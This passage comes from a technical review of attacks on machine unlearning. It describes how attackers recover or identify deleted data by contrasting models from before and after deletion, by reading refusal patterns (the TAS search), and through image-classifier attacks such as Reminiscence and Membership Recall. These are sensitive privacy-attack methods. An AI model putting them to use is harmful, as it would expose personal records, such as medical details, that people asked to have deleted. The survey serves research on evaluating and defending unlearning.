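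Later work also tries to recover deleted data. *ReTrace* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to steer an image generator towards the deleted data, and targets larger networks. *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2026) considers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious server in this setting can try to reconstruct deleted data from the updates that carry out the deletion. Qian and colleagues found that, with some adaptation, privacy attacks designed for image classifiers also work on language models, and vice versa.

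### Contrasting two language models

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. If the developer deletes a text and retrains, the tokens that continue that text should become less probable, while most others should change little. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, exaggerate this change to recover the text. Their attack scores each candidate token $v$ by

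$$q(v) \propto p_{\text{new}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}\right)^{w}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities from the original and retrained models. Setting $w = 1$ gives back the original model, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the two. The reasoning is that the original model behaves like a blend of the retrained model and the deleted texts, so extrapolating from the retrained model through the original one should lead towards those texts.

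Suppose a deleted medical record continues "was diagnosed with asthma". The table shows invented probabilities for two possible words and their scores with $w = 2$.

| Next word | Original model | Retrained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 35% | 40% | 0.31 |
| asthma | 30% | 5% | 1.80 |

The original model alone would output "diabetes" because it is a common diagnosis. Comparing the models from before and after deletion gives "asthma" instead, since its probability fell sharply once the record was removed.

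The ratio can also be high for words that make no sense in context. A word with a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in a billion in the retrained model would score 10, higher than both diagnoses. The attack therefore ignores any word that is much less probable in the original model than that model's most probable word.

The attacker needs the beginning of each deleted text and the next-token probabilities from the models before and after deletion. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned the pretrained versions again without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each sentence in the news articles and biology papers, and the question in each TOFU question-answer pair.

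Each output's score is its ROUGE-L recall, the share of the missing words that it contains in the right order. The table gives the percentage of texts with a perfect score. An output with extra words can still score perfectly, so this criterion is slightly looser than an exact match.

| Deleted texts | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
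| News | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Having both models more than doubled the yield in two cases, but on Llama 2 and the news articles it added only about five points. Wu and colleagues found that the gain shrank as they fine-tuned the original model for longer. A model that has thoroughly memorized a text will reproduce it without the contrast between the two models, so the contrast matters most for texts that the model has only partly memorized.

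In another test, on synthetic medical notes, the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and visit date. Perfect recovery rose from 14% with the original model to 21% with both models. The notes followed a template, which might make them easy to guess, but the attacker recovered none of them with the retrained model alone.

The best value of $w$ differed between the two models and fell with longer fine-tuning. A real attacker would have to choose $w$ without the deleted texts to check against, so these figures may somewhat overstate how much an attacker could recover. Adding unrelated texts to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as the developer had deleted, reduced recovery only slightly.

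### Rebuilding text from changes in the weights

An attacker with both sets of weights can reconstruct deleted text without knowing how it begins. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the gradient-matching attack on images to language models that classify text. The reconstruction version of its Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack (TULA) requires both sets of weights and knowledge of the unlearning algorithm. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the attack adjusts the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then converts them back to words.

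Du and colleagues trained models on 1,000 invented comments to predict the writer's age group or income, then deleted one comment using one of four heuristic unlearning methods. On the language model Pythia-1.4b, the attack recovered 66% to 82% of the deleted comment's words, depending on the method and dataset. It recovered 32% to 67% of the pairs of adjacent words, a better measure of whether the comment was readable. On OPT-1.3b, a model of similar size, it recovered 15% to 47% of the words and at most 22% of the pairs, so the output was often jumbled. Deleting only one comment from a small training set favoured the attacker.

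TULA also has a membership version, whose weakest attacker sees only each model's score for a candidate text. In a test with 64 texts, this attacker identified about 28 correctly for one mistake when the developer had retrained the model, and between 10 and 22 when the developer had used a heuristic method. Each result uses whichever of three scoring rules worked best in that case.

*TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text from text-generating models. The attacker needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but does not need any part of the deleted texts or need to know how many there were.

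The attack begins by comparing the model's embedding tables from before and after unlearning. Each table holds one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. A heuristic unlearning method that uses only the forget set usually changes only the rows for tokens that appear there, so the changed rows reveal the vocabulary of the deleted texts. In models that use the same table for input and output, every row changes, but the rows for tokens in the deleted texts tend to change most.

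The attack then builds sentences from this vocabulary one token at a time, keeping the candidates with the best scores:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{new}}(x) - \text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(x)^{a}}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is low for text that a model predicts well. The exponent $a$ grows with text length, so an odd opening can still score well, but a full sentence must be fluent to do so. With $a = 2$, a deleted sentence whose perplexity rose from 2 to 20 would score 4.5. A rise from 3 to 3.2 for an ordinary sentence would score about 0.02, and a rise from 1,000 to 1,500 for gibberish would score 0.0005.

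In its main experiments, *TRACE* deleted eight texts at a time from models that had trained on them for five epochs. It stopped each unlearning run when the model's perplexity was closest to a retrained model's, so the traces don't come from careless over-unlearning. After NPO, the attack perfectly recovered 94% of the deleted TOFU texts and 95% of the news sentences from Llama 2 7B, by the same ROUGE-L standard that Wu and colleagues used. When the developer deleted 128 texts at once, the attack recovered about 74% of the news sentences.

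The score counts a deleted text as recovered if any of the attack's outputs matches it, and it does not penalize wrong outputs. A real attacker would have a list of plausible sentences without knowing which came from the deleted data.

The attack also worked less well when the attacker had only the models' token probabilities. On TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the share of news sentences recovered perfectly after NPO fell from 51% to 28% when the attacker had no access to the weights and had to search the whole vocabulary. These models had trained for four epochs; with six, the figures were 84% and 58%.

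Retraining was much safer. After four epochs of training, the attack perfectly recovered only 5% of the deleted news sentences. Retraining probably also changes the embedding rows of retained tokens, which would hide the list of deleted tokens.

### What the second model adds

The original model already contained the text, so the leak caused by unlearning should be measured against what an attacker could extract from that model alone. By this standard, the leak is often modest. Most of the sentences in Wu and colleagues' best result could be extracted from the original Llama 2.

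The gain looks much larger in *TRACE*, where ranking sentences by the original model's perplexity alone recovered 38% of the news sentences instead of 95%. Even that 38% depended on the unlearned model, because that ranking used the same list of deleted tokens. It recovered only 14% with heuristic methods that also train on the retain set, which lengthens the list. An attacker without access to the unlearned model would presumably have done worse.

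An attacker with only the original model can extract many memorized passages but can't tell which of them somebody wanted removed. With the second model, the attacker can list those passages, which are more likely than most to be sensitive because someone asked a company to delete them.

Linear regression is the strongest case against deletion. An attacker who has the models from before and after the deletion can recover the whole deleted record, even though the original model alone reveals too little about any one record for a strong membership inference attack to succeed. Nearly all of the leak therefore comes from the deletion itself.

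It also shows that exactness does not explain why retraining a deep network protects the deleted text. Retraining a regression is exact too, but it has only one possible result, so the weight change contains only the deleted record's effect. Retraining a deep network adds random changes that hide this effect. The randomness hinders a membership attacker less, because the attacker already has the record and only needs to see its score change. This may be why retraining leaked more than the heuristic methods in TULA's membership test, although it was far safer against reconstruction in *TRACE*.

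None of these attacks shows that the new model still contains the deleted text. Wu and colleagues recovered almost nothing from the retrained models alone, and any claim that attacks work on an unlearned model alone needs separate evidence. Deleting someone's data from an open-weight model can therefore protect them from people who download only the new version, while making the data easier to find for people who kept the old one.

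## Traces of deletion in the unlearned model alone

Someone who downloads only the new version of a model, or first queries it after the deletion, can't compare its answers with earlier ones. U-LiRA works without earlier answers, but it needs a candidate record and many shadow models. Most unlearning methods train a model to behave differently on the forgotten data, and other attackers use that difference, if they can detect it, to infer what the developer removed.

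### Refusals that reveal the topic

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers most questions about the patient but refuses to answer one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests the link.

A single refusal is weak evidence of deletion, because models refuse for many reasons. Suppose a model has forgotten facts about one of 223 people. It refuses 95% of questions about those facts and 5% of questions about anyone else. Before the attacker asks anything, the odds against any particular person being the forgotten one are 222 to 1. If refusals are independent, each refusal to answer a question about that person multiplies the odds in favour by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probability that they are the forgotten person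 is 8% after one refusal, 62% after two and 97% after three.

Refusing more questions slows the attacker but doesn't stop them. If the model also refused half of all other questions, each refusal would multiply the odds that the name had been deleted by only 1.9, and the attacker would need nine refusals in a row before deletion became more likely than not.

Au and colleagues automate this reasoning in an attack called Targeted Active Search (TAS). The attacker sees only the text of the model's answers and has neither the original model nor the forget set. They collect names and common types of question from questions about the retained data. They first try a broad sample of combinations of the two, then use most of their remaining queries on the most suspicious ones. A name becomes more suspicious when the model refuses a question about it and less suspicious when the model answers normally.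 The attack gives less weight to types of question that the model refuses regardless of the name. Once the attacker has settled on a name, they ask a wider range of questions about it and take the ones the model refuses as their reconstruction of the forgotten prompts.

The tests applied each of three unlearning methods, NPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and LUNAR, to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. DPO here trains a model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. LUNAR steers the model's activations on forgotten questions towards those that produce "I don't know" answers. Besides TOFU, the datasets were DUSK, whose forgotten and retained documents overlap, and PISTOL, whose facts concern relationships between pairs of entities. TAS identified the forgotten entity or pair in every run.

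| Dataset | Possible queries | Queries used | Forgotten prompts recovered | Share of reconstructed prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

A reconstructed prompt counted as correct if a language model judged that it had the same topic as a forgotten one. This standard is loose because TOFU has similar questions about every author, so anyone who knew the name could guess many of the topics. Finding the name is the more impressive result, and it didn't depend much on the search algorithm. With the same number of queries, a standard algorithm found the right target in 85% to 93% of runs.

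TAS could still recover the prompts when unlearning suppressed the answers more thoroughly. After NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but TAS recovered 96% of the prompts.

The main limitation is that the attacker had only 24 to 223 candidate names to search. The forgotten name was always among them, because Au and colleagues assume that some facts about the forgotten entity remain in the retained data. The web data used to train a chatbot contains vastly more names, so the results apply best to an attacker who already has a short list, such as an employer checking job applicants. The attacker may also misjudge how many people the model has forgotten. When it had forgotten two, TAS always ranked both above everyone else, but on TOFU it returned the wrong number of names in 7 of 18 runs.

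### Comparison with people who never existed

A model also lacks knowledge of people who were never in its training data. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, therefore test whether a model answers questions about deleted authors differently from questions about authors it was never trained on. They rewrite the questions in TOFU's forget set to be about invented authors who appear nowhere in the training data. The attacker then scores how abnormal each of the model's answers to both sets of questions looks.

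One of their scores is based on whether an answer begins with "I" or contains negations such as "don't". After DPO removed 10% of the authors, this score separated deleted from invented authors with an AUC of 0.61 on a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.73 at 3 billion and 0.88 at 8 billion. On retrained models the AUC was about 0.5, so the separation did not come from the questions themselves.

Larger models may be easier to detect because their refusals are more selective. When asked about retained authors, the smallest DPO model supplied only 15% of the expected details, compared with 85% for the middle one and 98% for the largest. A model that fails on nearly every author makes the deleted ones hard to pick out, but it is also useless. Au and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which a narrow refusal exposes the target but broadening it damages the rest of the model.

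The trend with model size is less certain than it appears from those three AUCs. Tiwary and colleagues set the score's weights by hand and used it specifically for DPO. Their combined leakage score, which uses the most abnormal of several features, implies an AUC no better than 0.5 for the smallest model, 0.68 for the middle one and 0.65 for the largest.

Models unlearned with some other methods produced repetitive text instead of refusals. A repetition score had an AUC above 0.97 for detecting gradient difference, which works much like NegGrad+.

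NPO received a perfect leakage score on the two smaller models, but TAS recovered 94% of the forgotten prompts after NPO. This may be partly because the leakage score counts any AUC below 0.5 as safe, although an attacker could simply reverse their guesses. The comparisons also differ, since TAS is used to find a gap in knowledge among people the model has information about, whereas Tiwary and colleagues compare deleted authors with people it has no information about. Au and colleagues' main results show that an attacker can find the gap, but they include no retrained model, which might also have a noticeable gap, so they don't show that better unlearning would hide it.

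### What a model should say about a stranger

A model retrained without a person's data might admit ignorance when asked about them or make something up, so "I don't know" can be a valid answer from an unlearned model. But if the unlearned model usually invents answers about people who weren't in its training data, refusing only for deleted people reveals that they were deleted. To avoid this, it would have to refuse questions about both groups equally often and in similar words.

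Of the methods Au and colleagues tested, LUNAR comes closest to imitating ordinary ignorance. On Gemma 7B, its refusals resembled the model's usual response to unfamiliar questions. A version of TAS that used TOFU's original question wordings found the right author in only half of the Gemma runs, and most of the failures involved LUNAR. Merging questions that meant the same thing restored TAS's success rate to 100%.

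If a developer retrained a model without any text about a well-known politician, its ignorance would be conspicuous however it worded its answers, because outsiders know how much people have written about that politician. Most people would expect a model to know nothing about a private person. If the developer deletes only some of the records about a person, as with the woman's blog post, refusal may be the wrong behavior to aim for.

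A plausible false answer hides unlearning better than a refusal does. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues used gradient difference to make copies of Llama 2 7B unlearn one question each, and checked that the new answers were different but plausible. GPT-4 then saw each model's answers to five questions and had to pick the question that had been unlearned. It was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The drawback is that the model may now tell users false things about a real person.

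It also fails against an attacker who has the weights. Mou and colleagues unlearned each question by training small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters. For each of the five questions, they computed the ratio of the gradient in the adapters to the gradient in the rest of the network. The question with the highest ratio was the unlearned one 99% of the time. An attack that used only the overall size of the gradient was right 35% to 41% of the time. The 99% figure probably overstates the risk from a typical release, because they trained each model for 600 passes over a single question, and because a developer could merge the adapters into the main weights, which would presumably prevent this comparison.

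An attacker may also want to know whether a model has undergone unlearning at all. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to detect this and report over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten data. A positive result doesn't identify the deleted data, but it means a search like TAS may be worthwhile.

Developers may want some trace to remain to show a user that the deletion happened. Tiwary and colleagues gave two unlearned models extra training so that the developer could more easily confirm the deletion by comparing each model with the original. This also helped the outside attacker: the distance between the attacker's AUC and chance grew from 0.11 to 0.26 on one model and from 0.10 to 0.30 on the other.

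### Fine-tuning an image classifier to expose leftovers

An unlearned image classifier's weights may still make a forgotten class unusually easy to relearn. The Reminiscence Attack (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025, *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*) uses this to identify which class a developer deleted. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few images from a candidate class and counts the steps until the model classifies 75% of them correctly. A forgotten class tends to reach this level sooner than a class the model never saw.

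The Reminiscence Attack worked on models that had passed the usual tests. One method unlearns a class by training the model to give images from that class random labels. A vision transformer unlearned this way on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes misclassified every image in the forgotten class, as a retrained model did, and its test accuracy was within 0.6 points of the retrained model's. The attack still distinguished forgotten from never-seen classes with 95.5% accuracy, while two earlier attacks, adapted from single images to whole classes, reached 50.0% and 61.4%. The Reminiscence Attack's accuracy against the retrained model was 50%, so it was not simply picking out classes that are easy to learn.

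Xiao and colleagues think random labels mainly change the weights near the output, while earlier layers still group the forgotten images together. Across unlearning methods, the attack was more accurate when the model's internal grouping of images differed more from a retrained model's.

For single images, the attacker instead fine-tunes the model on retained images, or on images that LiRA confidently identifies as training data, and then runs LiRA. The fine-tuning tends to raise the model's accuracy on deleted images more than on unseen ones. The benefit was smaller than for classes. Against a method that dampens weights important to the forget set, attack accuracy on the 20-class data rose from 68.2% with LiRA alone to 75.3%. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached only 51.6% against SCRUB. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy up to 1.90 times that of earlier attacks for classes and up to 1.12 times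 for single images.

Both versions need the weights. An attacker without them can try the class version on a substitute model trained to imitate the target, but the single-image version becomes ordinary LiRA.

### Recovering the labels of forgotten images

The Membership Recall Attack instead aims to recover the correct labels of forgotten images that the attacker already has. In *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uses the unlearned model to label a mixture of forgotten and unseen images, then trains a second network on these labels, many of which are wrong. The attacker next selects the images on which the two networks agree most confidently, taking an equal number for each class, and trains the second network further on those. An attacker who has the unlearned model's weights also trains that model on the selected images. The labels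 improve as the attacker repeats this cycle.

Sui and colleagues knew of no comparable earlier attack, so they measured how much their attack improved on the unlearned model's own labels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after unlearning with SalUn, which trains on random labels but changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

| Model | Forgotten images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
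| Original | 100% | 83.3% |
| Unlearned | 11.7% | 48.6% |
| After attack, queries only | 61.5% | 69.7% |
| After attack, with weights | 99.7% | 82.9% |

The query-only attack's increase in accuracy on the deleted images, from 11.7% to 61.5%, is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. The developer had deleted only half of the training images in each of five classes. A retrained model would have learned those classes from the other half and would probably classify the deleted images about as well as test images. An accuracy of 11.7% is therefore severe over-unlearning, and the attack may just have reversed it.

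The result with the weights is harder to explain this way. The attacker had no correct labels for either group and treated both alike, yet accuracy was 17 points higher on the forgotten images. The five classes may be easier than average, but the gap was 38 points on CIFAR-100. The weights probably still held information about the particular images the developer had deleted.

Methods that targeted the forget set most precisely were often the easiest to reverse, which Sui and colleagues summarise as "precise forgetting, easy recalling". On CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning held the attack to 33.8% on the forgotten images even when the attacker had the weights, but it also cut test accuracy to 45.1%. How much a recovered label matters depends on whether it reveals more than anyone could see in the image, as the label on a medical scan may do if it is a diagnosis.

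## What an out-of-distribution test of forgetting measures

Most of the attacks so far query a model about the deleted examples or close variants of them. A developer who checks forgetting the same way learns little about how the model behaves on other inputs. For example, a classifier that no longer recognises a deleted photograph of a dog may still recognise a drawing of a dog.

An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source than the data the developer used to train, unlearn or check the model. Deleted information may come back when the model receives such an input. Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for a separate problem, in which the forget set is unlike the retain set. Deletion may then take more computation, or do more damage, than it would for typical data.

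Some unusual queries are also much closer to the deleted data than others. Someone can change a few pixels of a deleted photograph, reword a question about a deleted fact, or replace the photograph with a sketch of the same kind of object. The altered photograph is nearly identical to the deleted one, but the sketch may share only its category, so the model's answer to the sketch depends much more on data that nobody asked to delete.

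### The retrained model as the standard

It's tempting to count every correct answer to an unusual query as a failure to forget. But the definition of unlearning doesn't ask for wrong answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, write the requirement as

$$f_{\text{unlearned}}(x) \approx f_{\text{retrained}}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

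The comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data applies to sketches and reworded questions as much as to the deleted examples. For a group of shifted inputs, such as all sketches of tigers, a simple measure is the unlearned model's accuracy minus the retrained model's. As with single examples, a positive gap suggests leftover information and a negative gap suggests over-unlearning. Zero accuracy is the right target only if the retrained model also scores zero.

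Equal accuracy is still a weak test, because two models can be wrong in different ways. Cho and colleagues looked at image generators made to forget the style of Van Gogh. Generators trained without any examples of the style still produced browns, blues and wavy backgrounds when given his name, whatever the random seed. Two unlearning methods scored 98% and 100% on the usual test, which checks only that a classifier doesn't label the output as Van Gogh. But their pictures had no consistent style, or hardly any style at all, unlike those from the generators trained without Van Gogh.

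Cho and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of outputs. Their measure, FADE, draws samples $x$ from each model for the same prompt $c$ and checks how probable the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ret}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ret}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ret}}(x \mid c)}\right]$$

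Here $p_{\text{ret}}$ and $p_{\text{unl}}$ are the retrained and unlearned models' probabilities. A value of zero means the two models respond identically to the prompt. On TOFU and on the image generators, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning, even as the usual scores improved.

### Deleting sketches of tigers

The choice of standard matters most when the developer deletes a category in one style and keeps it in others. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) used photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings of 26 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same categories in several visual styles, or *domains*. They deleted only the sketches of tigers, keeping all other tiger pictures, and did the same for lions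 and scissors in separate runs.

The table gives each model's accuracy afterwards. Before unlearning, accuracy on the other classes was about 96%.

| Deleted sketches | Model | Sketches of that class | Same class in other domains | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Retrained | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Tiger | Fine-tuned on retain set | 87.8% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Tiger | Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 85.3% |
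| Tiger | Ahmed and colleagues | 3.9% | 16.3% | 76.7% |
| Lion | Retrained | 53.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Lion | Fine-tuned on retain set | 81.8% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Lion | Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Lion | Ahmed and colleagues | 0.6% | 1.5% | 80.9% |
| Scissors | Retrained | 45.1% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Scissors | Fine-tuned on retain set | 63.4% | 98.6% | 96.3% |
| Scissors | Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 72.4% |
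| Scissors | Ahmed and colleagues | 0% | 0.8% | 77.2% |

The retrained model recognised 80% of the sketched tigers without having trained on any of them, because it had learned what tigers look like from photographs, paintings and clip art. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that under retraining "the deletion never takes place". This is true if the goal was to remove the concept of a tiger, but wrong if it was to remove the influence of the sketches, because never training on them removes their influence as completely as possible.

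By the influence standard, plain fine-tuning came closest to retraining in all three cases, although some influence of the deleted data remained. The fine-tuned model recognised 82% of sketched lions, 28 points more than the retrained model. Longer training probably doesn't explain this gap, because the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the other classes was only about a point higher. A developer who expected zero accuracy would estimate the remaining influence at 82 points, nearly three times the actual gap. Ahmed and colleagues' method removed too much. Its accuracy on sketched tigers was 76 points below the retrained model's, and it also failed to recognise most of the tigers it was not asked to forget.

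Some of that spread was deliberate, because their method includes a term that pushes the model to forget retained pictures too, more strongly for those that resemble the deleted sketches. Gradient ascent has no such term, yet it wiped out recognition of the class in every domain, so forgetting can spread without one.

The design of the classifier suggests why. For an image $x$ and a candidate label $y$, it computes a score called the energy and picks the label with the lowest:

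$$E(x, y) = w^\top\left(f(x) \odot e(y)\right) + b$$

Here $f(x)$ holds the image's features, $e(y)$ is a learned list of numbers for the label, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. Sketches and photographs of tigers share the same $e(\text{tiger})$, so an easy way to make the model reject "tiger" for sketches is to make it less likely to accept that label for any picture. Even with the image network frozen, training the later layers brought the error on sketched tigers to 61%. High error on photographs may mean only that the model rejects the label for any picture, so it doesn't show that the model can no longer tell a tiger from a lion.

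Ahmed and colleagues' method also does poorly as concept removal, because a model trained without tigers should still recognise everything else. Their method cut accuracy on the other classes by 15 to 19 points, and gradient ascent cut it by 11 to 26. They say their method preserves more accuracy than gradient ascent, which is true for lions and scissors but not for tigers. Forgetting tigers did the most damage to the most similar class, lions, cutting accuracy by 75%, and forgetting scissors did the most damage to pliers, cutting accuracy by 46%. But forgetting lions cut accuracy on tigers by only 9%, so similarity alone does not reliably predict which other classes will lose accuracy. These results come from one small network and one subset of DomainNet.

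A developer who wants to remove the concept could instead add more data to the forget set. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) examines how few examples a developer has to delete before the remaining data no longer reflects the statistical patterns of an unwanted source. In tests on synthetic data, toxic comments, spam messages and CIFAR-10, careful selection required 15% to 72% fewer deletions than random selection. For the tigers, though, the other three domains also contain the concept, so selecting sketches more carefully could not remove it.

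### Forgetting that stays in one domain

Forgetting doesn't have to spread from one dataset to another. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making CLIP forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10 while still recognising those in ImageNet. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with text, and it can classify a picture by finding the label that fits best. The method fine-tunes selected layers to forget, trains on similar pictures that the model should still recognise, and then averages the weights with the original model's.

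After unlearning, one version of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 airplanes fell from 81.3% to 7.6%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, but its accuracy on ImageNet airplanes fell only from 53.6% to 49.8%. A larger version showed a similar pattern, falling from 69.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 airplanes and from 51.9% to 45.7% on ImageNet airplanes. The larger model's accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell from 62.3% to 41.2%, so its general ability suffered much more than its recognition of ImageNet airplanes.

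Zhang and colleagues call this precise forgetting. An attacker who tested the model on ImageNet would call it a failure, since the concept of an airplane is still there. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which look very different from CIFAR-10's tiny images, so it presumably recognises CIFAR-10 airplanes through what it learned from other airplanes. A CLIP model retrained without the CIFAR-10 images would probably still recognise most of them, which would make 7.6% severe over-unlearning by the retrained standard, though nobody retrained CLIP to check. The experiment shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour on one source of pictures without changing it much on another, but that is a different aim from removing either the influence of training data or a concept.

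Gradient ascent was far less selective on the airplanes. It cut the first version's accuracy on ImageNet airplanes from 53.6% to 0.2% and ruined its accuracy on the rest of ImageNet too. But when Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make CLIP forget sketches of cars, accuracy on the sketches fell from 68% to 2%, while accuracy on cars in other styles fell only from 83% to 50%. How far the damage from gradient ascent spreads can therefore vary between experiments, so we shouldn't generalize from the total collapse on DomainNet.

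*Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Kawamura, Goto and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for domain-specific forgetting. A self-driving car should recognise real cars but not react to a picture of one on a roadside advertisement. This is difficult because models like CLIP represent a car in much the same way whatever style it is drawn in. On a small subset of DomainNet, training the model to be accurate on some domains and uncertain on another gave an error of only 49% on the domain it was meant to forget. Also training it to separate the domains and adjust to each image's style raised that error to 73%, while accuracy on the remaining domains fell from 85% to 78%.

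So the model had to learn something new, the difference between drawings and photographs, before it could selectively ignore the drawings. Retraining without the drawings would not teach it to do this. Kawamura and colleagues treat higher error on the forgotten domain as better. That suits the self-driving car, but higher error is weak evidence that any training data has lost its influence.

### Classes that survive a move to a new domain

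In other cases, recognition on shifted inputs is a clear failure. Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained in one domain and then adapted to another using only unlabelled pictures from the new domain. Their example is a land-use classifier that should stop recognising airports when it is adapted to a new region. The new region's training pictures contain no airports, so one might expect the classifier to forget them.

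It doesn't. The table gives accuracy in the new domain on three classes that were absent from the adaptation data.

| Dataset | Adapted only | Adapted, then fine-tuned | Retrained without the classes, then adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | 90.1% | 82.8% | 0% |
| OfficeHome | 58.1% | 49.2% | 0% |
| DomainNet-126 | 38.7% | 20.4% | 0% |

Zero is the right standard here because the retrained model never saw these classes in either domain. In the tiger experiment, the model still learned the class from the other domains. Recognising a supposedly forgotten object in an unfamiliar style can therefore mean that unlearning succeeded in the tiger experiment but did not happen at all in this one.

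Devalapally and colleagues remove the classes during adaptation without access to the original images. They generate artificial images that the model confidently assigns to a forgotten class, then train the model to divide that class's probability among the remaining labels in proportion to their existing probabilities. This reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0% on all three datasets and kept accuracy on the rest within about a point of a retrained model's. They note that suppressing a classifier's output may leave traces inside it, and 0% accuracy can't rule that out.

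The fine-tuning results also conflict with those of another paper. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports that when the forgotten and remaining data don't overlap, fine-tuning on the remaining data is enough for the best unlearning performance, because networks tend to lose knowledge that training no longer reinforces. In Devalapally and colleagues' experiments, the classes didn't overlap, yet fine-tuning removed less than half of the accuracy on every dataset. They fine-tuned on only part of the new domain's data, so more training might have worked better, but a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee that a short fine-tuning run will work.

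### Forget sets unlike the rest of the data

The other meaning of out-of-distribution concerns the deleted records. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) analysed certified unlearning for both typical and unusual forget sets in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. In their in-distribution case, all the training data comes from the distribution on which the model will be tested, and an adversary chooses which of those records to delete. In the out-of-distribution case, only the retained data has to come from that distribution, and the deleted records can be anything.

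For typical data, a simple procedure is enough. The developer trains the model until it is very close to the best fit. After a deletion request, the developer continues training from those weights on the retain set alone, again until very close to the best fit, and then adds random noise to the weights. The noise hides whatever small difference remains between this model and a retrained one. The computation needed for unlearning grows in proportion to

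$$n d \log\left(1 + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}\,\left\lVert\theta^*_{\text{all}} - \theta^*_{\text{retain}}\right\rVert^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $d$ the number of weights and $\alpha$ the error that the developer will accept. As before, a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger certificate, though this proof measures closeness in a slightly different way. The last term is the squared distance between the best fit to all the data and the best fit to the retain set. Unlearning is quick if the deleted records hardly moved the best fit.

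With this procedure, a developer can delete a fixed fraction of the data, roughly $\sqrt{\alpha}$, regardless of how many weights the model has. Training with differential privacy and ignoring deletion requests would allow a fraction of only about $\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon/d}$. For a model with 10,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, this second fraction is 100 times smaller.

The result for typical data assumes a limit on how strongly any one record can influence the weights. Ordinary least-squares regression has no such limit, so a single outlier can make unlearning slower than retraining from scratch. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 numbers, of which 999 average zero and one is a million. The original model's answer is 1,000, and the right answer after deleting the outlier is zero. If each training step halves the remaining distance, getting within 0.001 of zero takes 20 steps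 from 1,000 but only ten when retraining from a starting value of 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that one record can make the starting distance as large as an adversary likes, so an adversary could plant data and then request its deletion just to waste the developer's computing power.

Unlearning the outlier requires more training but doesn't leak more data, because the developer still trains until the certificate holds. The theorem is therefore not evidence that unusual people's data survive certified deletion.

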